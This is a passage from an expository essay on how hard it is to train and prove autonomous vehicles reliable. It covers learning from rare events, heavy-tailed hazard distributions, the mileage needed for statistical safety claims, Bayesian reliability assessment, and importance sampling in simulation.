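All of this assumes that a system learns a situation the first time it sees it. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that neural networks often need far more examples. Training a network means repeatedly taking a batch of examples, calculating how the network's settings should change to improve its answer on each one, and applying the average change. If only one example in a million shows a dangerous event, nearly every batch contains none. When one does appear, the changes calculated from ordinary driving can outweigh the change calculated from it.

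Liu and Feng define the rarity r of dangerous events as −log₁₀ of their probability, the same formula that converts a failure probability into a number of nines. They prove that the variance of the average change, a measure of its noise, is at least 10^r times what it would be if the calculation ignored ordinary examples. For one-in-a-million events, the variance is at least a million times greater. The proof assumes that the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average and that dangerous examples do not produce unusually large changes. Liu and Feng say neither assumption has to hold exactly.

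The variance grows exponentially with rarity, r, but because r is a logarithm, this means only that each extra nine of rarity multiplies the variance by ten. A batch ten times as large would cancel that increase. Engineers have to keep enlarging the batch as the car improves, since a safer car has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The number of variables adds to the difficulty. A dangerous moment on the road is usually a combination of weather, road layout and the actions of several people, and ten conditions with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations. Liu and Feng explain in a 2022 version of the paper that deep learning handles many variables well but struggles when informative examples are rare. Older methods for simulating rare events struggle when there are many variables. According to the 2024 paper, the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical examples in driving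 often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

Liu and Feng say that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the tail is not essential. This differs from Koopman's example, in which a single rare hazard is harmless once someone has seen it. The two difficulties can also combine. A heavy tail means there are many hazards to find, and the curse of rarity means a network may need many examples of each before it learns it.

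### Mobileye's case against simply adding data

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) combines the two difficulties in one calculation. The paper presents the view of Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems and argues against relying on a single network that learns to drive by imitating people, an approach it associates with Tesla.

The argument starts from the fact that many driving situations have several correct responses, while a recording shows only the one the driver chose. Ordinary driving therefore keeps producing slightly contradictory training examples, even after the network handles it well. Over T training steps, the useful signal from a situation with probability p grows in proportion to pT, while the noise from ordinary driving grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds the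 noise only when T is larger than about 1/(dp²). If d is 10,000 and p is one in a million, that takes about 100 million steps, so the network encounters the situation about 100 times before learning it.

With a power-law tail, this halves the exponent for the memorising learner, which squares the factor by which the data must grow for each extra nine. At a = 2, one more nine takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times, and at a = 1.5 it takes a million times as much instead of 1,000 times.

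The proof, in an appendix to the post, describes a small network with one hidden layer. Ninety percent of its training examples are of one common type, with two equally likely correct answers, and the rest are rare examples with one correct answer each. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), an earlier, related theory paper by the same two researchers, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, explains that a camera sees a tractor somewhere in the picture much more often than directly ahead. A system that learns to recognise tractors anywhere therefore needs less data than one that learns only from how the driver reacts.

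The mathematics shows how ambiguity could slow learning, but it does not establish how large the effect is in a real car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the result fits the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, which they say has an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data. However, the exponent usually quoted from the Chinchilla work for training data is closer to 0.3, and the same cut would then take about five million times as much.

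### What driving data show about tails

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a heavy tail in recordings of real traffic. They used data on human drivers from German highways and from roads in the United States and China. Their data on automated vehicles came from Waymo, Argoverse 2 (another self-driving dataset), and several experiments with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

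A trained neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation for the likely error. Each deviation is the gap between the real and predicted acceleration, divided by that standard deviation. The fitted curve gives the chance of a deviation larger than x as (1 + x/s)^(−1/κ), where s sets the scale and a larger κ means a heavier tail. For large x this is a power law, and the added 1 makes the chance equal to one at x = 0, as it must be.

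The curve fitted well, explaining about 97 percent of the variation on average, though only 74 percent in the worst case. With s fixed at 5, the average κ was 0.210 for human drivers and 0.209 for automated vehicles. At those values, about one deviation in 27 is larger than five standard deviations. Under a standard bell curve, it would be one in 1.7 million. Chen and colleagues report that the bell curve underestimated the frequency of such deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average.

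That comparison probably exaggerates how heavy the tail is. The factor of 71,000 implies that about 4 percent of deviations were beyond five standard deviations. If the standard deviation is correct, no distribution can have more than 4 percent of its values that far out, and it can reach 4 percent only if all the other deviations are exactly zero. The network's predicted standard deviations were therefore probably too small. A bell curve with a more realistic width would still have underestimated how often the most extreme deviations occur, but by a much smaller factor at five units.

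The fitted values also vary more than the word "uniform" in the title suggests. For Argoverse 2, κ was 0.81, which indicates an extremely heavy tail. For forward acceleration at one intersection, κ was 0.015 with a very large s, which makes the curve almost exponential over the range that matters.

Chen and colleagues then used both curves to simulate traffic. The bell curve produced no crashes among human drivers in 35.3 million miles, when about 70 would be realistic. The shifted power law produced 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with a real rate of about 2. For automated vehicles it produced 1.3, compared with a real rate of 0.6 to 1.0. Both rates are the right order of magnitude, which simulators often fail to achieve. But the significance tests imply that each is based on about ten simulated crashes or fewer.

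Even if the fit is right, it describes the size of momentary changes in acceleration, not the number of kinds of situation, so it cannot show whether the real world is closer to Koopman's 100 kinds or his 100,000. The power law also cannot hold for arbitrarily large changes, because tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake.

### When one lesson covers many situations

The main objection to these models is that modern AI systems do more than memorise. A car trained on dry and wet roads may cope with a damp one. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and they list better generalisation and reasoning among the possible solutions to the curse of rarity.

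Generalisation speeds up the march of nines only if the car gets better at handling new situations as its experience grows. The failure rate from unseen situations is the unseen share multiplied by the chance of failing in one. If a car handles 90 percent of new situations correctly, it fails a tenth as often as a memorising learner, which makes it one nine better. If the figure stays at 90 percent, the car gains that nine only once, and at a = 2 its next nine still takes 100 times as much data.

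A car might handle rare situations by learning reusable parts, just as someone who understands stop signs, poles and pedestrians separately can make sense of many combinations of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses a learner that picks up the rules for building its inputs instead of memorising each input whole, which greatly reduces what it has to learn. However, if the rules' frequencies follow a power law, the error still falls with the exponent 1 − 1/a, where a now describes how common the rules are. Learning the parts therefore helps most when few of them are rare.

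Koopman's example shows how much it matters whether one fix solves related problems. The table covers the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, divided into equal groups. Each group has a shared cause that engineers can fix after seeing one surprise from that group.

| Kinds cured by each fix | Separate causes | Danger left after a billion miles | Miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 million |
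| 10 | 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 22 billion |

Fixes that each cure ten kinds barely help, while fixes that each cure a thousand turn the hard world into the easy one.

There is some evidence that real failures come in groups. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor, an AI agent that looks for the common cause behind a vision system's mistakes. In one case, it proposed that the system tended to miss people whose head or legs were hidden. It could then search for other pictures of people partly hidden in this way, whether by a car bonnet or loose clothing, and use them for training. They argue that the tail is huge but that such tools can list what is in it. This is again a company describing its own product, and the post does not report how much the failure rate fell.

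Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a similar example from his own team's work. An early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, including those in raincoats and safety vests, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

But he still doubts that developers can fix enough edge cases this way. Many are unusual combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car should drive on after stopping for the first and remain stopped for the second. He also notes that retraining sometimes fails to fix the problem it targets. He thinks that catching enough edge cases is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis will need remote human help in the meantime.

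Current driving models vary widely in how well they handle rare scenes in tests. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared six models on a collection of unusual situations without training them on it. Three of the six reason before acting. One of these, Alpamayo 1.5, performed best, with an average path error of 3.3, compared with 10.0 for the better of the two standard end-to-end models. But AutoVLA, another reasoning model, had the highest average error of the six, at 22.1. The paper concludes that reasoning models generalise better but that generalisation to rare scenes is still limited.

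Such collections also cover only the more common of the rare situations. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released about 12 hours of challenging scenes from Waymo, of types that each occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. Such types could still be thousands of times more common than a one-in-a-hundred-million hazard. Training on rare scenes still seems worthwhile. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding them helped more than adding randomly chosen scenes.

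Another reply is that the harm from any one failure has a limit. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical fire insurer whose possible losses follow a power law with a tail so heavy that the average loss is infinite. A reader objected that no claim could exceed the value of all the buildings the company insures. Such a cap makes the average finite and lets engineers set a target, because the expected harm from unseen situations cannot exceed their total probability multiplied by the worst possible harm. The cap does not make those situations easier to find, however, and Koopman's example still works if every surprise is equally harmful.

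A car can also be safe in a situation it can't interpret, if it detects that something is wrong and slows down or requests help. Koopman has recommended this since 2018, but in his 2026 essay he says recognising when to request help is far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Telling a heavy tail from a thin one

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote in 2024 that "no one knows how the long tail is structured". Learning its structure could take much less driving than fixing every problem in it. In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, the first 30 surprises would include at least one repeat more than 99 percent of the time. With 100,000 kinds, the chance of a repeat would be about 0.4 percent. At one surprise per million miles, thirty million miles would therefore be enough to tell the two cases apart, although fixing every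 kind of surprise in the harder case would take hundreds of billions of miles.

The log would have to include situations the car now handles. A log of failures alone would be misleading, because a situation would never reappear in it after a perfect fix, so even a small set of hazards would look like an endless series of new ones.

For less extreme cases, engineers could count how many different kinds of situation the log contains as it grows. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) surveys the mathematics of such counts. With a power-law tail, the number of kinds grows in proportion to n^(1/a), so at a = 2 a log ten times as long contains about 3.2 times as many kinds. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the log's length adds about the same number of new kinds, and with a finite list the count eventually stops rising.

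The share of kinds that appear only once also helps distinguish a power-law tail from a thin one. As the log grows, this share settles at 1/a with a power-law tail (half of all kinds at a = 2, two thirds at a = 1.5) but keeps falling with a thin tail. Hutter found that more than half of the different words in a 20,469-word passage from a book appeared only once, as expected from the very heavy tail of word frequencies.

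These tests depend on sorting situations sensibly, and engineers would have to check whether the results held with finer or coarser categories. They would also have to repeat the tests as new vehicles and road layouts appeared. The tests cannot detect hazards that occur much less than once over the distance a log covers. A group of dangers that together occur once in ten billion miles would probably not appear in a billion-mile log, whether the group contained one kind of danger or a million.

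## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A failure-free test record can't rule out a rare hazard, but it does limit how high the overall failure rate can plausibly be. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it survives n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 100 trials on average has a 13 percent chance of surviving 200 trials and a 5 percent chance of surviving 300. So if a system gets through 300 trials without failing, either its failure rate is below about 1 in 100 or it had a lucky run that had at most about a 5 percent chance of happening.

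### The rule of three

The number of failure-free trials a claim needs is the n that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n failure-free trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Nines to show | Failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
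|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 7 months |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 57 years |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 570 years |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

In the debugging experiments, finding the faults that had to be fixed for each new nine took ten times as much testing as for the one before. The table shows that demonstrating reliability also takes ten times as much testing for each new nine, even when the system needs no more repairs.

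A system whose failure rate is exactly the target, p, has only a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires 3/p trials without a failure. A system that is ten times better has a 74 percent chance, and one that is a hundred times better has a 97 percent chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a system one or two nines better than the claim. Allowing one failure gives such a system a better chance of passing, but the test then needs about 4.7/p trials.

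### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They treated each mile as a trial and took the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the human baseline. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is at least this safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's rate of 1.10 for 2025 gives almost the same answer.

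The required distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99 percent confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50 percent, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components.

Testing for milder accidents takes far less driving because they are more common. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. But many injuries go unreported, which makes the human baseline uncertain, and a lower injury rate does not necessarily mean a proportionally lower death rate.

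A large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how much driving it would take to estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent. After x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate, so a 20 percent margin requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Halving the margin of error would take four times as long.

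Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could prove before anyone allowed mass use. That is different from asking whether a large fleet already on the road has turned out to be safe.

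Both points are fair. Jones's fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months, but the test would put everyone sharing the road with the cars at risk. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die over that distance.

### Why small improvements are harder to prove

Kalra and Paddock's third question was how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that it was safer than human drivers. The answer depends on how much safer it is and on the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars' death rate is 20 percent lower, 5 billion miles give only 50 percent power, and 80 percent power takes 11 billion. If it is 5 percent lower, 80 percent power takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

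Small improvements are hard to prove because death counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100 deaths, the count typically varies by about 10 either way. A fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause about 80 deaths, which is below 100 by only twice that variation. A fleet that is 90 percent safer would cause about 10. Over a tenth of that distance, human drivers would cause about 10 deaths, so a fleet that caused 8 would provide almost no evidence of being safer, though a fleet that caused only 1 would still provide convincing evidence.

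The table gives the shortest test that achieves 95 percent confidence and at least 80 percent power. Kalra and Paddock's formula approximates death counts with a bell curve, which works well only when there are about 30 or more deaths. The table instead uses the exact Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events.

| True reduction in death rate | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected from the cars | Most deaths allowed |
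|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.9 billion | 141 | 113 | 121 |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 19.4 | 9.7 | 12 |
| 90% | 435 million | 4.7 | 0.47 | 1 |

When a Poisson process produces m events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m) and the chance of seeing exactly one is me^(−m). In the bottom row, cars pass if they cause at most one death. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would average 4.74 deaths and have a 5 percent chance of passing. Cars with a tenth of the human death rate would average 0.47 deaths and pass 92 percent of the time. Proving the 20 percent reduction takes about 30 times as many miles.

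Cutting the failure rate by 90 percent adds a full nine of reliability, while cutting it by 20 percent adds about a tenth of a nine. A whole nine is therefore much easier to detect than a small fraction of one, but each new nine takes more testing because it starts from a lower failure rate. Once a fleet has a tenth of the human death rate, proving another tenfold cut takes 4.35 billion miles.

All these figures are calculated as if the human death rate were exactly known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the standard might be out of date by the end of a test lasting decades.

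### Life tests for aircraft systems

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a life test, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and wait for them to fail. The system in their example has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average.

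One failure would not be enough to tell the system apart from one that is one nine worse. If the engineers accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting the better system and a risk of about 1 percent of accepting the worse one, they would have to wait for three failures. That would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies of the better system. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten copies.

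*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) put the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands, or four nines. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines forbade engineers to assume that safety-critical software was any more reliable than this. Cheaper computing has probably made it practical to demonstrate lower failure rates since then, at least where realistic tests don't require a physical vehicle or power station.

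### What a clean record predicts

A regulator deciding whether to let a system keep running may care more about whether it will fail soon than about an upper bound on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini answered this question with Bayesian statistics, which represents a person's initial uncertainty as probabilities (the prior) and updates them as evidence arrives.

Littlewood and Strigini represented having no prior knowledge of a system's failure rate, λ failures per hour, by treating every value of λ as equally likely. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t hours without a failure, the updated probability density for λ is te^(−λt). The probability of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this density, which is t/(t + s).

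A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without a failure. After a year without failure, it has a 91 percent chance of running for another five weeks and a 9 percent chance of running for another ten years. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

The one-half probability depends on a prior that Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. Another common prior for representing ignorance, which gives more weight to low failure rates, raises the probability to 71 percent. With that prior, the system would still need about 330 million failure-free hours to have an even chance of running a billion more without failure.

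A short test can support a much stronger conclusion only if the customer starts with strong beliefs about the system's reliability. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a customer wants a 50 percent chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. A test without failures is enough only if the customer already put the chance at 46 percent, so the test adds just four percentage points.

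### Where strong prior beliefs could come from

A developer's past record can provide some evidence, but less than it seems to. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is only 92 percent. The formula also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and nobody knew how to measure that similarity for software.

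Careful engineering is also evidence that failures will be rare, though it is hard to convert into a number of nines. Rushby examined DO-178B, the guidelines then in use for aircraft software. They set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The limit on the failure rate is 100 times stricter for the catastrophic category, a difference of two nines, and Rushby found it hard to see how the one extra objective, a more thorough form of code testing, could account for that.

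Rushby preferred an idea from Littlewood, that software might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long people used it. An assessor can rarely be certain that software is perfect but may be able to estimate the probability that it is. The chance of failure on a given demand is then no higher than the chance that the software is imperfect. This approach works best for small, simple programs, such as a monitor that watches a complicated system and triggers a safe response when something goes wrong. A neural network that drives a car is a poor candidate, because engineers have no general way to prove that what it learned is correct.

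### Combining design evidence with road miles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits the RAND problem using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors can seldom justify that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, those details can determine the result. In the conservative method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use a theorem to find the least favourable prior consistent with them.

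In the main example, the assessor is 90 percent sure before road testing that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst case for the other 10 percent is that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because testing would soon expose a much more dangerous car. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1, so testing has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. A car with the human death rate has a 1 in 2.1 chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the assessor needs 69 million deathless miles instead of 275 million.

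An assessor who starts only 10 percent sure needs 476 million miles. At 50 percent the figure is about 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's, and at 95 percent the car needs no road testing. The saving comes entirely from the prior, and this prior is bold. An assessor who uses it must be 90 percent confident of about ten nines of reliability per mile before the car has driven on a public road.

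The method requires many more miles after a death. To show a rate of no more than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor in the main example needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1 billion under ordinary uninformed priors. The assessor's only initial belief was that the car is so safe that even one death would be surprising, so a death counts heavily against that belief. No number of safe miles can support a claim of greater safety than the assessor originally vouched for.

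Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that more cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed, even when no failures occur. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a 99 percent chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor trusts only the total probability this prior gives to each of three broad ranges, the requirement rises about tenfold to 46,861, roughly the same increase as for an extra nine of reliability.

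### What happens after an update

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. After a software update, the earlier miles were driven by a different version, and a bad fix could have made the new one much worse. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that old data are often a poor guide to a changed system, and that experts should instead estimate how the change has affected its reliability.

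Zhao and colleagues calculated how such a judgement affects the amount of testing a new version needs. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles needed |
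|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt requires 19 million miles of testing, which would take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars more than ten months. A developer who updates the software every few weeks would never finish testing one version before the next update.

In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has no such direct belief about the new version, only 80 percent confidence that it is no worse than the old one. More evidence about the old version eventually stops helping, because its record is also what one would expect if the old version were excellent and the update had made it worse.

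Moving an unchanged car to another city creates the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for it. Rushby's general requirement is that each kind of case must come up exactly as often in testing as in real operation. Suppose a tenth of real driving is on wet roads, where a car causes deaths at 20 times the permitted rate, and the car never causes a death on dry roads. Its overall death rate is twice the limit, but no amount of dry-road testing would reveal this. Accelerated tests deliberately break Rushby's rule and then correct for it.

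Test drivers cause a further mismatch, because a driver who takes over may have prevented a crash, and engineers then have to work out what the car would have done without the takeover. The calculations also assume that trials are independent, but repeated trips on the same route may each add little new evidence. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier conservative Bayesian work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected the results.

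### Claiming safety only for the next stretch

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest that an assessor estimate a fleet's chance of getting through a limited period without a mishap, instead of trying to prove that its lifetime failure rate is low enough. If the chance is high enough, the fleet operates for that period. If it has no mishaps, that record supports operating for a longer period.

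The simplest version assumes a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. With probability 1 − P it has some unknown failure rate, and the calculation uses whichever rate gives the worst prediction. A very high rate would already have produced failures, and a very low one would probably produce none in the next period of operation, so the worst rate lies in between. The result depends only on P and on how long the next period is compared with the safe operation so far.

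| Next stretch, as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An assessor who gives the system an even chance of being fault-free can be 95 percent confident that it will run without failure for a further period a fifth as long as its failure-free record. To be equally confident about a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must already be about 95 percent sure that the system has no faults, because the record adds almost nothing.

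A growing fleet uses up the permitted period of operation faster. In one example, five vehicles operate for 24 months, and P is 0.92. They accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up those 600 vehicle-months, but if ten new vehicles join every month, they last only about 10 months. If three join each month for the first year and ten each month after that, they last about 15. Bishop and colleagues suggest using such calculations to decide how fast a fleet may grow. As long as no failure occurs, the permitted period continues to lengthen.

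The method suits driverless metro trains or mining trucks better than cars on public roads. These vehicles do a limited job in a controlled place, and their safety monitors may be simple enough to have a real chance of being fault-free. Their owners also tend to avoid changing them. For a car that relies on machine learning, Bishop and colleagues instead start from confidence that its failure rate is below some small limit. This works much the same way at first, but as the fleet drives further, failures become likely even at a rate below the limit, and the assessor needs new evidence to justify a lower limit.

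In the simplest version of the method, a single mishap also destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong sign that something was wrong. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and they had not yet extended the method to cover this case. They note that repairing a learned system after an accident may not make it safer.

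In their example for public roads, the early claims are modest. The assessor is 80 percent sure that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is close to the human rate for fatal accidents, and wants 90 percent confidence that the next stretch of driving will be free of accidents. Each safe car-month then supports about three more. One test car can become three after a month, and a fleet of nine with 13 safe car-months behind it can continue for another 4.3 months. This three-to-one ratio holds for about the first million kilometres. A car with 15 times the human death rate would also have a 90 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

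## Simulation and other ways to find rare failures sooner

Road testing is slow mainly because dangerous situations are rare in normal traffic. Engineers can make them common in a simulator and see failures much sooner. But a car that often crashes in deliberately dangerous traffic may still be very safe in normal traffic, so engineers need a way to convert the simulated failure rate into a real one.

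### How importance sampling recovers the true rate

Importance sampling lets engineers test mostly on dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate in real use. They weight each result by the situation's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 100,000, and the test car crashes in a tenth of these cases. It never crashes otherwise, so its true failure rate is one per million trips. The engineers know how common the cut-ins are but not how often the car crashes. They set the simulator to produce a dangerous cut-in on one trip in ten.

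| | Normal traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Trips that end in a crash | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Trips needed for about 100 crashes | 100 million | 10,000 |

In 10,000 simulated trips, the car meets about 1,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times. Cut-ins are 10,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, or one per million trips, which is the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 10 percent, the same as for an estimate based on 100 crashes in normal traffic.

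The weights are only as accurate as the traffic data they come from. If the data made cut-ins look ten times rarer than they are, the estimated failure rate would be ten times too low, and the car would appear to have an extra nine of reliability.

### When a kind of failure never appears

Suppose the same car also crashes whenever a lorry ahead drops its load, which happens on one trip in a million. The true failure rate is then two per million trips. If the simulator has no falling loads, the estimate stays at one per million, and running more simulated trips narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

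Including falling loads helps little if they are too rare. If they occur on one simulated trip in 10 million, a tenth as often as in reality, each resulting crash has a weight of 10. A test of 10,000 trips has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no falling load, in which case the engineers' estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining 0.1 percent of tests, one such crash makes the estimate about 500 times too high. Statisticians call the estimate unbiased because its average over many tests is the true rate, but in almost every test it is too low.

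*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate the failure probability without any sign of it in the results. In the paper's example, a system fails when a quantity that follows a standard bell curve is too far above or below zero, but the engineers concentrate their tests on the upper side. If the limits are set at 4 and −3 for illustration, the true failure probability is about 1 in 720, but 10,000 tests centred on 4 would put it at about 1 in 32,000, with an apparent error of only 2 percent. The estimate would be 44 times too low, an error of more than one and a half nines.

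In one experiment, a simple version of a standard method found only one of the two regions where failures occurred. Its estimates were consistently about 50 percent too low, although its apparent error was usually below 5 percent.

### Learning where the failures are

Engineers rarely know in advance which situations to make more common. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to find them. A computer simulates a batch of drives, selects the most dangerous (say, the worst 1 percent), makes similar drives more likely in the next batch, and repeats. Few early drives end in a crash, so the researchers ranked drives by how close in time the cars came to colliding.

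They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of a California highway with a test car and five other cars, which were driven by neural networks trained on videos of real traffic. The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary sampling, partly by boxing in the test car and making the cars behind it 20 percent faster.

The method reduced the number of simulations only modestly for events that were not very rare. With 100,000 weighted simulations, the researchers got about the same precision as with 250,000 ordinary ones for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, but learning which drives to simulate had taken another 500,000. In later work on a driving system that used camera images, they used only 20,000 simulations for learning.

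Drives can't be ranked by near misses when a test records only success or failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got round this by using data from earlier versions of the system, which failed more often. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final version mostly under those conditions. They tried this in simulation, with a racing car and a humanoid that had to stay standing.

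| Goal | Runs with random testing | Runs with targeted testing | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one car crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the car's crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians for five trained systems, so the ratios do not match exactly. The last two give the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. Estimating a rate is harder than finding a failure because it requires samples of every important kind of failure.

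Random testing could also make very different systems look equally good. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Targeted testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

The method works only if weak versions fail in much the same situations as the final one. The software debugging records give some reason to doubt this, because engineers tend to find and fix the most frequent faults first, so the faults that remain may have caused few of the early failures. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient if the final system's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

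### Dense reinforcement learning

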